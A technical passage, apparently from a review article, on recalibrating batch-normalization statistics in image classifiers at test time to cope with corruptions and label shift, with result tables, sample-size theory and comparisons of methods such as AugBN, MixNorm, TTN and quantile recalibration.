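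The standard ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly and 39.2% of corrupted ones, a loss of 36.9 points. Recalibration on all images recovers 11.5 of those points, or 31% of the loss. The share is 23% on ImageNet-C and 50% on CIFAR-10-C in the figures of Burns and Steinhardt. The ImageNet-C results therefore do not fully support the conclusion of Schneider and colleagues that shifts in means and variances explain most of the loss. The results do support the narrower claim in the same paper that corrupted images still contain features the network can use, because new statistics could not help if the corruption had destroyed all of those features.

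### Gains for other networks

Schneider and colleagues recalibrated all 25 pretrained networks in the torchvision software library with 2,000 images each. This lowered the mCE in every family of architectures, typically by about 10 points. Benz and colleagues tested six of these networks with 32 images and found accuracy gains between 5.4 points (Wide ResNet-101) and 10.1 points (VGG-19 with BN). The three that were most accurate before recalibration gained the least.

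Recalibration also improves networks trained for robustness (see the table above). AugMix mixes randomly altered versions of each training picture, and DeepAugment produces altered pictures by disturbing image-processing networks. After recalibration, a ResNet-50 trained with both had an mCE of 45.4, the best published for that architecture as of 2020.

The table also shows how much of a training method's robustness lies in the weights and how much recalibration would supply anyway. With frozen statistics, AugMix improves the mCE by 11.4 points over standard training. After both networks are recalibrated, its lead is still 11.2 points, so AugMix and recalibration address almost entirely different effects of corruption. Training on pictures in altered styles leads by 7.4 points with frozen statistics but by only 2.7 after recalibration, which suggests that it mostly makes the weights robust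 to shifts that new statistics would remove. This fits the view that BN statistics describe style.

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist tiny pixel changes that an attacker has chosen to cause errors. Benz and colleagues recalibrated two ResNet-50 networks trained this way on ImageNet. With frozen statistics, the two networks had accuracies of 31.1% and 23.8% on ImageNet-C, both lower than the standard network's. Recalibration raised these to 46.9% and 38.1%. Networks pretrained on billions of additional photographs gained little or nothing from recalibration.

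### Mean, variance and depth

Benz and colleagues then replaced only one of the two statistics. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | Network | Frozen | New mean only | New variance only | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-20 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 79.3 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-56 | 70.7 | 71.7 | 81.6 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-20 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 47.3 | 44.5 |
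| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-56 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 52.4 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-18 | 32.9 | 29.0 | 23.4 | 41.8 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 34.2 | 48.7 |

On the CIFAR sets, replacing only the variance is enough, and replacing the mean as well lowers accuracy. On ImageNet-C, replacing either statistic alone makes the network perform worse than leaving both frozen. Benz and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater complexity of ImageNet but do not propose a more specific mechanism.

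The $ax+b$ model suggests one. Frozen BN turns the normalized clean activation $z$ into $az + c$. If only one statistic is new, the layer computes

$$\text{new variance only: } \frac{x'-\mu}{a\sigma} = z + \frac{c}{a}, \qquad \text{new mean only: } \frac{x'-(a\mu+b)}{\sigma} = a\,z.$$

Replacing only the variance corrects the scale but divides the offset by $a$. The offset therefore shrinks when a corruption increases a channel's spread ($a > 1$) and grows when it reduces the spread. In the earlier fog example, with $a=0.5$ and $c=-1$, the layer would return $z-2$. Replacing only the variance should therefore work well for corruptions that add activity, as noise often does, and badly for those that weaken it, such as fog or low contrast. On CIFAR most of the gain comes from noise, while on ImageNet low contrast and fog also contribute large gains.

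The model doesn't explain why replacing only the mean also hurts on ImageNet-C, since $az$ has no offset. But the formula covers only one layer. A wrong scale in one layer changes the mean that the next layer should subtract, and such errors can build up over the network's 50 layers.

In another experiment, Benz and colleagues divided networks into front, middle and rear thirds and recalibrated one third at a time. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in per cent.

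| Network | Frozen | Front third | Middle third | Rear third | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 68.2 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 67.2 | 73.0 |
| ResNet-56 | 70.7 | 80.9 | 73.1 | 70.9 | 81.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 73.5 | 84.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 83.7 | 75.6 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| VGG-19 | 72.9 | 82.4 | 72.5 | 72.8 | 81.0 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 78.4 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 86.8 |
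| ResNeXt-29 | 75.0 | 83.8 | 78.3 | 76.6 | 85.5 |
| DenseNet | 76.7 | 86.0 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 87.6 |

For seven of the eight networks, replacing the statistics in only the front third gives most of the gain from replacing them all, or an even larger gain. Replacing them in only the rear third gives almost none. A likely reason is that corrected front layers pass better activations to later layers, so the stored statistics there fit again. Correcting the rear layers can't undo distortion that has already passed through the front.

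Nado and colleagues found the same limit in a ResNet-20. Using batch statistics only in the last BN layer gave noticeably worse results on CIFAR-10-C than using frozen statistics throughout. They also trained a ResNet-20 whose only BN layer sits directly before the final classification step. Batch statistics in that layer preserved most of the improvement, so the last layer alone can provide much of the benefit when no earlier layer uses frozen statistics.

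Both groups ran these layer experiments on CIFAR. On ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues measured a large shift in late layers even after updating the earlier ones, so the late layers may matter more on that dataset.

### Gains and losses for single corruptions

Averages hide large differences between corruptions. Benz and colleagues recalibrated a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 with 32 images per corruption. They also trained the same architecture on each corruption and used its accuracy as an approximate upper bound. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) reports results for individual corruptions for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, recalibrated in batches of 128. All values are accuracies in per cent at severity 3.

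| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, frozen | CIFAR-10-C, recalibrated | CIFAR-10-C, trained on the corruption | ImageNet-C, frozen | ImageNet-C, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 27.6 | 45.5 |
| Shot noise | 46.3 | 63.7 | 88.4 | 25.1 | 43.2 |
| Impulse noise | 59.2 | 66.4 | 91.5 | 25.1 | 44.5 |
| Defocus blur | 83.1 | 83.0 | 91.7 | 38.0 | 37.2 |
| Glass blur | 51.2 | 62.5 | 87.6 | 16.9 | 32.4 |
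| Motion blur | 65.9 | 75.6 | 90.4 | 37.7 | 50.2 |
| Zoom blur | 71.8 | 78.9 | 90.9 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Snow | 76.7 | 70.4 | 90.0 | 35.2 | 47.5 |
| Brightness | 90.4 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 69.6 | 72.1 |
| Contrast | 80.6 | 80.6 | 91.6 | 46.0 | 64.1 |
| Pixelation | 73.1 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 46.2 | 64.4 |
| JPEG compression | 76.1 | 68.8 | 86.4 | 59.3 | 63.0 |

On CIFAR-10-C, recalibration helps most with Gaussian noise, where it closes about half of the gap between the frozen network and the upper bound. On brightness, the frozen network is already within 1.2 points of the upper bound, and recalibration lowers accuracy by 7.8 points. It also lowers accuracy on snow and JPEG compression.

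These losses probably come from the new statistics rather than from the corruptions. The recalibrated ResNet-20 never exceeds 83% accuracy, even on images that the frozen network classifies well, as if replacing the statistics always lowered accuracy by several points. Statistics from 32 tiny images are imprecise, and a small network may be sensitive to that. Burns and Steinhardt, who used all test images and a larger network, lost only two points on clean CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet-C, results improve for brightness, snow and JPEG compression. Mehrbod and colleagues tested 19 corruption types there, and only defocus blur got worse, by 0.8 points, while Gaussian blur improved by 0.7.

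The column for networks trained on the corruption shows how much accuracy new statistics fail to recover. Benz and colleagues report a remaining gap of about 25 points for the noise types, glass blur and motion blur. Their figures support this for noise and glass blur, but show a gap of only 14.8 points for motion blur. Part of each gap comes from imprecise statistics. Closing the rest requires different weights, since training on noisy images makes the filters respond to patterns that survive the noise.

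### Confidence

Recalibration also affects how far a network's confidence can be trusted. Confidence here means the probability that the network assigns to its top class. In a well-calibrated network, about 80% of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of deviation from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $T$ predictions into bins $B_i$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

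$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{T}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_i)-\mathrm{conf}(B_i)\bigr|$$

If a network classifies 1,000 images with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 700 right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.2 in that bin. Burns and Steinhardt measured the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after recalibration on all test images. Their results include TinyImageNet-C, a corrupted version of a smaller, 200-class ImageNet, and Stylized ImageNet, which contains images with new textures.

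| Test set | Accuracy, frozen (%) | Accuracy, recalibrated (%) | ECE, frozen | ECE, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 | 21.5 | 11.3 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7 | 40.1 | 25.0 | 15.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 30.9 | 12.9 |

An overconfident network becomes better calibrated if its accuracy rises or its confidence falls. On CIFAR-10-C the ECE falls by about as much as accuracy rises, so higher accuracy could account for the whole improvement. On Stylized ImageNet accuracy rises by only 3.1 points while the ECE falls by 18, so confidence must also fall substantially. Nado and colleagues saw both effects in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Recalibration made its predictions slightly less confident, and at any given level of confidence more of them were correct.

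Nado and colleagues found that temperature scaling with frozen statistics gave worse calibration under corruption than recalibration did. Temperature scaling divides the network's final scores by one number chosen on labelled clean images. They suggest that BN with batch statistics acts like a temperature that adjusts to each batch, because a larger variance in the batch shrinks the activations more. Recalibration also worked well with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. The recalibrated ensemble's calibration on CIFAR-10-C barely changed with corruption severity.

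They caution that a low ECE does not prove that predictions are good. A network that gives every class the same probability and is right only as often as chance has an ECE near zero. In the table above, accuracy rises as ECE falls, so the lower ECE does not come from uninformative predictions like these.

### Recalibration as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use recalibration, mostly as a simple baseline for newer methods. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey of methods that keep adapting as conditions change, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) classify adapting normalization layers as a parameter-efficient approach. *Tempora* (2026) compares nine methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with a ResNet-50 and batches of 64. AdaBN is one of three that need no gradients. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) uses recalibration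 on CIFAR-10-C under the name BN-adapt, and examines whether a more elaborate method, which skips unsuitable images during its updates, ends up behaving like BN-adapt.

Some larger methods now also include recalibration. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes computing BN statistics at test time as a common strategy. It builds on CoTTA, which uses the statistics of the test batch, and on AdaContrast and RoTTA, which keep a moving average of the statistics over the test images.

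Mehrbod and colleagues recently measured this baseline on ResNet-50. Recalibration in batches of 128 raised accuracy from 41.6% to 53.1%, averaged over 19 corruption types at severity 3. Schneider and colleagues measured the same 11.5-point gain in 2020, although they averaged over 15 corruption types at all five severities. Mehrbod and colleagues also tested Tent, which recalibrates and then adjusts the affine parameters by gradient descent to make predictions more confident. It reached 53.1% too, so its entire gain in this experiment came from the new statistics.

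They use their own method to test whether matching only the mean and variance leaves much of the shift uncorrected. For each channel, it records 101 percentiles of the activations on 10,000 training images. At test time, it replaces an activation at, say, the 30th percentile of the corrupted batch with the 30th-percentile value from training, interpolating linearly between the recorded percentiles. In theory, this can undo any corruption that preserves the order of a channel's activations, whereas replacing the mean and variance can undo only changes of the form $ax+b$.

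The more flexible correction reached 54.4% accuracy, only 1.3 points more than recalibration, and it did worse than recalibration on defocus and Gaussian blur. Percentiles estimated from 128 images are imprecise at the extremes, which may have lowered its accuracy. Even so, the result suggests that the shape of each channel's distribution accounts for little of the error that remains after recalibration.

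The percentile method does not need BN, so Mehrbod and colleagues also applied it to trained networks that have no stored statistics. It raised accuracy by 2.4 points for a ResNet-50 with GN and by 3.0 and 3.8 points for two vision transformers with LN. Normalizing each image separately had therefore not removed all of the shift in these networks, and a correction after training could remove part of the rest.

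## Statistical theory and tests of how many images recalibration needs

Recalibration gave most of its gain with 32 images, but with far fewer the new statistics become unreliable. The mean and variance of four foggy images reflect the fog, but they also depend on which four images are used. Frozen statistics are precise because they come from 1.2 million training images, but they describe clean images.

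### Blending the two sets of statistics

The partial replacement of Schneider and colleagues combines the two. Let $\mu_s, \sigma_s^2$ be the frozen statistics and $\hat\mu_t, \hat\sigma_t^2$ the statistics of $n$ test images. The layer then normalizes with

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N\mu_s + n\hat\mu_t}{N+n}, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \frac{N\sigma_s^2 + n\hat\sigma_t^2}{N+n}.$$

The pseudo-sample size $N$ is the number of images the frozen statistics count for. With $N=16$, a single test image gets about 6% of the weight (1/17), 16 images get half, and 1,000 get 98%. A very large $N$ leaves the network almost unchanged. Schneider and colleagues recommend values between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 images are available. They chose $N$ by trying a range of values on the four extra corruption types.

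### A lower bound on the mismatch

To study the choice of $N$, they model a single channel and treat each test image as one activation drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The mismatch is the squared Wasserstein distance between the blended statistics and the true ones, $W^2 = (\bar\mu-\mu_t)^2 + (\bar\sigma-\sigma_t)^2$. It varies from batch to batch, and its average has no simple formula, so they derive a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ for that average. The lower bound is

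$$L = \underbrace{\left(\sigma_t - \sqrt{\tfrac{N}{N+n}\sigma_s^2 + \tfrac{n-1}{N+n}\sigma_t^2}\right)^2}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{\frac{N^2}{(N+n)^2}(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}_{\text{offset}} + \underbrace{\frac{n}{(N+n)^2}\,\sigma_t^2}_{\text{noise}}.$$

- **Spread** compares the true standard deviation with the one that the blend gives on average. It contains $n-1$ instead of $n$ because deviations from a sample's own mean come out slightly too small.
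- **Offset** is the part of the shift in the mean that the blend fails to correct. The frozen mean has weight $N/(N+n)$, so that share of the shift remains.
- **Noise** comes from estimating the mean on few images. The mean of $n$ draws has variance $\sigma_t^2/n$, and multiplying by the squared weight $n^2/(N+n)^2$ gives the term.

The table works this out for a channel whose mean moves from 0 to 1 and whose standard deviation grows from 1 to 2.

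| Test images $n$ | $N=0$ | $N=2$ | $N=8$ | $N=16$ | Frozen statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 2.29 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 2.00 |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

With eight images and no blending, noise accounts for almost all of the mismatch $L$ (0.50 of 0.52). At $N=2$ the noise falls to 0.32, while spread and offset add only 0.07 and 0.04. At $N=16$ the frozen statistics get two thirds of the weight and $L$ rises to 0.92, still less than half the frozen value of 2. With a single image and no blending, the mismatch is four times the frozen value, partly because the variance estimated from a single number is zero. Blending lowers it to 1.96, only slightly below the frozen value.

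$L$ is only a lower bound, and it is loose when there are few images. For $n=8$ and $N=2$, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1.8, so the true average could be well above 0.43. Schneider and colleagues report that the values of $N$ that minimize either bound roughly match those that work best in practice.

The formula also gives a rule of thumb for the number of images. Without blending, $L$ is close to $\sigma_t^2/n$, and for frozen statistics it is $(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2+(\sigma_t-\sigma_s)^2$. New statistics therefore win once

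$$n > \frac{\sigma_t^2}{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2+(\sigma_t-\sigma_s)^2}, \quad\text{approximately.}$$

In the example above, three images are enough. In the earlier fog example, where the mean falls from 2 to 1 and the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5, one image is enough, giving $L=0.5$ compared with 1.25 without recalibration. A corruption that shifts the mean by a fifth of a standard deviation and leaves the standard deviation unchanged needs about 25 images. So no single number of images suits all corruptions, or all channels under one corruption.

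### What the model leaves out

Schneider and colleagues say that the model disregards the special structure of neural networks. One omission is that an image supplies many activations per channel. Eight images give about 25,000 activations in a channel of 56 by 56 positions, and the model counts them as eight. Treating all 25,000 as independent would also be wrong, because neighbouring positions often cover the same patch of sky or fur. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the channel's variance consists of differences between whole images, and the rest varies independently from position to position. The mean over $n$ images then has variance

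$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{HW}\right).$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, each image provides about as much information as ten independent activations. In deep layers, where the grid has shrunk to 7 by 7 and a channel may respond to whole objects, $\rho$ is probably larger and each image provides less information.

The model also treats an error in the estimated mean as plain noise, although the image being classified is one of the images used to compute the statistics. If it is the only one, the layer subtracts the image's own average from every channel, which removes any information about the class that the average contained.

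Finally, the model covers one channel in one layer, and estimating accuracy from the distance requires assuming that error rises in proportion to it. Measurements in ResNet-50 roughly support this assumption within one family of corruptions.

### Measured sample-size curves

Schneider and colleagues measured the mCE of ResNet-50 for many combinations of $n$ and $N$. The frozen network scores 76.7.

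| Test images $n$ | $N=1$ | $N=4$ | $N=16$ | $N=64$ | $N=256$ | Best $N$ tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 81.1 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 16 |
| 4 | 81.1 | 74.7 | 67.5 | 69.8 | 74.1 | 16 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 69.4 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 72.1 | 32 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 64 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 61.4 | 256 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.1 | 61.6 | 256 |

Without any blending, ResNet-50 needs about eight images to beat its own frozen statistics. With $N=16$, one image is enough and lowers the mCE to 71.4. This is a much larger gain than the worked example would suggest, possibly because each image has many positions. With the best $N$, one image also lowers the mCE of networks trained for robustness, from 65.3 to 61.8 for AugMix and from 63.4 to 60.1 for the network trained on adversarial noise. A poor choice of $N$ can do harm, since one image with $N=1$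 gives an mCE of 117.8, worse than AlexNet.

Blending helps most when few images are available. With blending, eight images work about as well as 32 without it. The gains level off at 16 to 32 images.

If only the mean mattered, the best $N$ in the formula for $L$ would be $\sigma_t^2/(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$, which doesn't depend on $n$, and summing over many channels would not introduce a dependence. In the table, however, the best $N$ rises from 16 to 256 as $n$ grows. With 512 images the noise should be negligible, yet giving the frozen statistics a third of the weight still improves the mCE by 0.7 points. The frozen statistics therefore seem to do more than reduce noise. Perhaps some layers work better with a partial correction, but these experiments cannot show which ones.

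*Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) found a curve of the same shape on CORe50, a dataset of object images from 11 domains that is not a corruption benchmark. The gain from recalibration rose with batch size and then flattened, and small batches could lower accuracy.

### Altered copies of a single image

A system that must answer at once, such as a phone, cannot wait for eight images. *SITA* (Khurana, Paul and colleagues, 2021) uses only one. Its method, AugBN, makes two altered copies of the image by rotating, flipping and recolouring it, then runs all three through the network together. Each BN layer computes its statistics with half the weight on the original and half on the copies, then blends them with the frozen statistics. The frozen share is 70% on CIFAR-10-C and 90% on ImageNet-C, which for one image corresponds to an $N$ of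 about 2 and 9.

To avoid choosing this share in advance, a further step classifies the picture with eight different shares, keeps the three predictions with the lowest entropy (those that put most of the probability on few classes), and takes their majority vote. The table gives accuracy in per cent at severity 5 for a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

| Statistics, one image at a time | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
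|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 61.4 | 20.5 |
| The image alone, no blending | 55.8 | 0.3 |
| The image, blended with $N=16$ | 65.1 | 24.5 |
| The image and copies, blended (AugBN) | 71.8 | 25.0 |
| AugBN with the vote | 73.1 | 25.5 |

On ImageNet-C, nearly all the gain comes from blending, and the copies of the test image add half a point. Blending also provides nearly all the gain on two other architectures that Khurana and colleagues tested there, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, where the copies add 0.1 and 0.2 points. The lead on CIFAR-10-C is larger, at 6.7 points, but AugBN also gives the test image about five times as much weight there as $N=16$ does, so the copies may not account for all of it. Copies of one image are not independent, and Khurana and colleagues note that the variance may not fall in proportion to the number of copies.

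The 0.3% accuracy is close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. This fits with how ResNet-50 classifies images. It uses channel averages, and normalizing an image by itself gives every channel the same mean whatever the picture shows.

### Running averages over earlier images

Earlier test images are a better source of data than altered copies of the current image, provided they have the same corruption. Schneider and colleagues report, without figures, that a running average over the test set comes close to full recalibration even when the images arrive one at a time. *MixNorm* (Hu, Uzunbas and colleagues, 2021) combines such an average with statistics from the current image and one cropped or flipped copy, which get a weight of 1% to 20% depending on the benchmark. The running average starts at the frozen training statistics, and each new image contributes 0.1%, so the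 training statistics still make up 37% of the average after 1,000 images and almost none of it after 10,000.

Hu and colleagues tested the ingredients separately and together on CIFAR-10-C, in a stream that mixed all 15 corruptions. Statistics from the image alone gave an error of 78.2%, and adding the copy lowered it to 68.7%. Frozen statistics gave 50.5%, the running average alone 38.5%, and the full mixture 32.0%. In this test, replacing frozen statistics with the running average lowered the error by 12 points, and including the current image lowered it by another 6.5.

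When each stream contained one corruption at severity 5, MixNorm had an error of 21.8% at batch size 1 on CIFAR-10-C with a Wide ResNet-28. Tent, which relies on batch statistics, had an error of 90.0% at batch size 1 and 18.6% at batch size 200. MixNorm did less well on ImageNet-C, where its error was 74.4% at every batch size. That is about the same as AugBN, which keeps no memory of earlier images, while Tent reached 62.7% with batches of 64.

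That is hard to reconcile with the report of Schneider and colleagues, because a running average over 50,000 images should be precise. One possible cause is how MixNorm computes the variance. It averages the variance within each image, measured around that image's own mean, and so leaves out the variation between images:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within images} + \text{variance of the image means}.$$

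If a channel responds strongly to a few classes, its mean varies widely from image to image. MixNorm's variance for that channel would then be too small and the normalized activations too large. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A variant, MixNormBN, uses statistics from the whole batch and updates the running average faster when the batch is large. On ImageNet-C, it matches MixNorm at batch size 1, with 74.0% error, and Tent at the largest batch sizes, with 62.7% error.

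DUA, the method of *The Norm Must Go On* (2021), also adjusts the stored statistics gradually as test images arrive. In one of the paper's comparisons, DUA has an average error of 52.0% over 15 corruption types, against 54.4% for a recalibration baseline, but its error is higher than the baseline's on three of the types.

*DELTA* (2023) found that on CIFAR-100-C, statistics from single batches were inaccurate, while a moving average over batches was more stable and gave higher accuracy. The paper also warns against using the average in methods that train the affine parameters during testing. Gradient descent then does not account for the effect of normalization, and the parameters can grow without limit, as Ioffe and Szegedy found. *DELTA* avoids this with batch renormalization, which keeps the batch statistics in the gradient computation and corrects the result towards the moving average.

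### A separate weight for each channel

All these methods use the same weight for every channel, although the rule of thumb above implies that a channel with a large shift should rely on the test images and a channel with hardly any shift should keep its frozen statistics. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, learn a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each channel of each layer:

$$\tilde\mu = \alpha\hat\mu_t + (1-\alpha)\mu_s, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = \alpha\hat\sigma_t^2 + (1-\alpha)\sigma_s^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)(\hat\mu_t-\mu_s)^2.$$

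The formula of Schneider and colleagues omits the last term. With this term, $\tilde\sigma^2$ is the variance of a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ of the activations comes from test images and the rest from training images, and the two groups have different means. The term always raises the variance estimate, which should help when a corruption increases the variance of the activations. But fog and low contrast reduce that variance, and then the term moves the estimate away from the true value.

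Lim and colleagues set the weights after training and before deployment, with labelled training images:

1. They alter each training image to imitate a corruption.
2. For every channel, they compare the gradients of the affine parameters for the clean and the altered version. A large difference marks the channel as sensitive and gives it a high starting $\alpha$.
3. They adjust $\alpha$ by gradient descent to classify the altered images correctly, with a penalty for moving far from the starting value. All other weights of the network stay fixed.

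At test time the network only has to compute batch statistics. The table gives the error rate (%) of a Wide ResNet-40-2 at severity 5, averaged over 15 corruptions.

| Benchmark | Statistics | $n=200$ | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Frozen | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| | New only | 14.5 | 15.0 | 17.1 | 26.3 | 35.7 | 90.0 |
| | Blend of Schneider and colleagues | 12.2 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 14.5 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
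| | TTN | 11.7 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Frozen | 46.8 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| | New only | 39.3 | 40.2 | 44.0 | 59.1 | 80.7 | 99.0 |
| | Blend of Schneider and colleagues | 36.6 | 36.9 | 38.2 | 41.2 | 43.3 | 44.0 |
| | TTN | 35.6 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 57.7 |

Statistics computed only from the new images begin to outperform the frozen ones between 4 and 16 images on both benchmarks, consistent with the figure of about eight for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Even with 200 images, blending the two beats using the new statistics alone by more than two points, which again suggests that the frozen statistics do more than reduce noise.

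TTN's learned weights beat the simple blend by one point or less at batch sizes of 64 and above. With one image they do worse, by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 13.7 on CIFAR-100-C, where TTN is also worse than the frozen network. This is probably because $\alpha$ stays the same for every batch size, whereas the simple blend's weight, $n/(N+n)$, shrinks with the batch. Lim and colleagues offer variants of TTN that do better on small batches. Averaged over the six batch sizes, the simple blend is level with TTN on CIFAR-10-C (14.0% error against 13.9%) and better on CIFAR-100-C (40.0% against 42.3%).

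### Estimating quantiles instead of two numbers

Adaptive Quantile Recalibration, the percentile method of Mehrbod and colleagues, involves a similar trade-off, because estimating 101 percentiles per channel requires more data than estimating a mean and a variance.

The extremes are the hardest to estimate. In batches of 128 images, the smallest value is consistently higher than the minimum of the 10,000 reference images, and the largest is lower than their maximum. Mehrbod and colleagues therefore estimate the training extremes from small samples too. They draw 100 values, record the smallest and largest, repeat this 1,000 times and average the results. On corrupted ImageNet images, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 30.8% to 33.7% with batches of 128, and from 33.7% to 34.6% with batches of 512. Using 11 percentiles instead of 101 lowered accuracy at severity 5 with batches of 128 from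 33.7% to 27.0%, below the 32.5% of plain recalibration.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent at severity 3, averaged over 19 corruption types. Mehrbod and colleagues abbreviate plain recalibration as "TTN", but Lim and colleagues use the same name for a different method.

| Benchmark and network | Unadapted | Recalibrated, 128 images | Percentiles, 128 images | Recalibrated, 512 images | Percentiles, 512 images |
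|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 (BN) | 55.4 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 75.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-50 (BN) | 47.2 | 63.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 | 64.6 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 (BN) | 41.6 | 52.7 | 53.9 | 53.1 | 54.4 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 (GN) | 55.7 | – | 56.6 | – | 58.1 |

The averages of 53.1% and 54.4% in the previous section come from a table of single corruptions labelled as using batches of 128, but they match the results for 512 images here. On ImageNet-C, percentiles lead recalibration by about the same margin at both sizes. On CIFAR-100-C, they do worse than recalibration with 128 images and match it with 512.

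The number of images matters more for the network with GN than for the two vision transformers, which gain about as much from 128 images as from 512. At severity 3, the network with GN gains 2.4 points with batches of 512 images but only 0.9 with 128. At severity 1, where there is little to correct, percentiles from 128 images lower its accuracy from 70.6% to 69.0%, while percentiles from 512 images raise it to 70.8%.

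## Counterexamples where recalibration gives no gain or lowers accuracy

Even when there are enough test images to make the new statistics precise, the correction can still be wrong, because a channel's mean and variance also change for reasons other than corruption. Burns and Steinhardt base their criticism of recalibration on this point. The correction is exact if a corruption follows the $ax+b$ model, but the layer must infer $a$ and $b$ from the mean and variance alone. If activations change differently across images or positions, or if the test set contains a different selection of images, the layer corrects for a shift that the activations never underwent.

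They show this with three constructions, each consisting of a small calculation and an experiment on real images.

### A different mix of classes

Label shift is a change in class frequencies between training and test. In the first calculation, a single activation $x$ separates two equally common classes, $y=-1$ and $y=+1$. Within each class, $x$ is normally distributed with mean $2y$ and standard deviation 1. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of $x$ and misclassifies 2.3% of images.

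Now suppose the share of the negative class rises to 7/8 while the images themselves stay the same. The frozen classifier still errs on 2.3%, but the mean of $x$ falls from 0 to $\tfrac78(-2)+\tfrac18(2) = -1.5$. Recalibration restores the old mean by adding 1.5 to every activation, which moves the centre of the negative class from −2 to −0.5. About 31% of that class then lies above zero, so the total error is 7/8 of 31%, or about 27%. Matching the variance as well does not change the error, because multiplying by a positive number preserves every sign.

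If the negative class has share $p$, recalibration puts the two classes at $-4(1-p)$ and $4p$.

| Share of the negative class | Its centre after recalibration | Error, frozen | Error, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 60% | −1.6 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 75% | −1.0 | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| 87.5% | −0.5 | 2.3% | 27.0% |
| 100% | 0.0 | 2.3% | 50.0% |

A mild imbalance costs little. Nearly all the added error falls on the common class, which recalibration pushes towards the decision boundary.

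Burns and Steinhardt recalibrated a Wide ResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10-C images from only the first few classes, while the network could still choose any of the ten. Accuracy was 83.6% when they used images from all ten classes. The fewer classes they used, the lower the accuracy, and with a single class it fell below 50%.

The damage came from recalibrating the deep layers. Freezing the last 16 of the network's 37 BN layers kept accuracy high even with images from only one class, while freezing the first layers instead did not help. Shallow layers respond to edges and colours, which occur in every class, whereas deep layers respond to patterns specific to a few classes. Freezing the deep layers should sacrifice little of the gain from recalibration on CIFAR-10-C, where Benz and colleagues obtained most of it from the front third of the layers. It may sacrifice more on ImageNet-C, because there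 the late layers still shift after the early ones have new statistics.

Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, found the pattern of the calculation in single classes. They recalibrated a CIFAR-10 network on images of one class only, and it then did very poorly on that same class. Their remedy works on channels as well as layers:

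1. Before deployment, they run labelled training images through the network one class at a time and measure how far each channel's statistics move from the stored ones.
2. At test time, the channels that moved most keep their frozen statistics, and the others receive new ones. The frozen share rises in a straight line from 0% in the first BN layer to 100% in the last.
3. The network's first predictions give an estimate of the class mix. The method weights the class scores by this estimate, selects the channels again and makes the final predictions.

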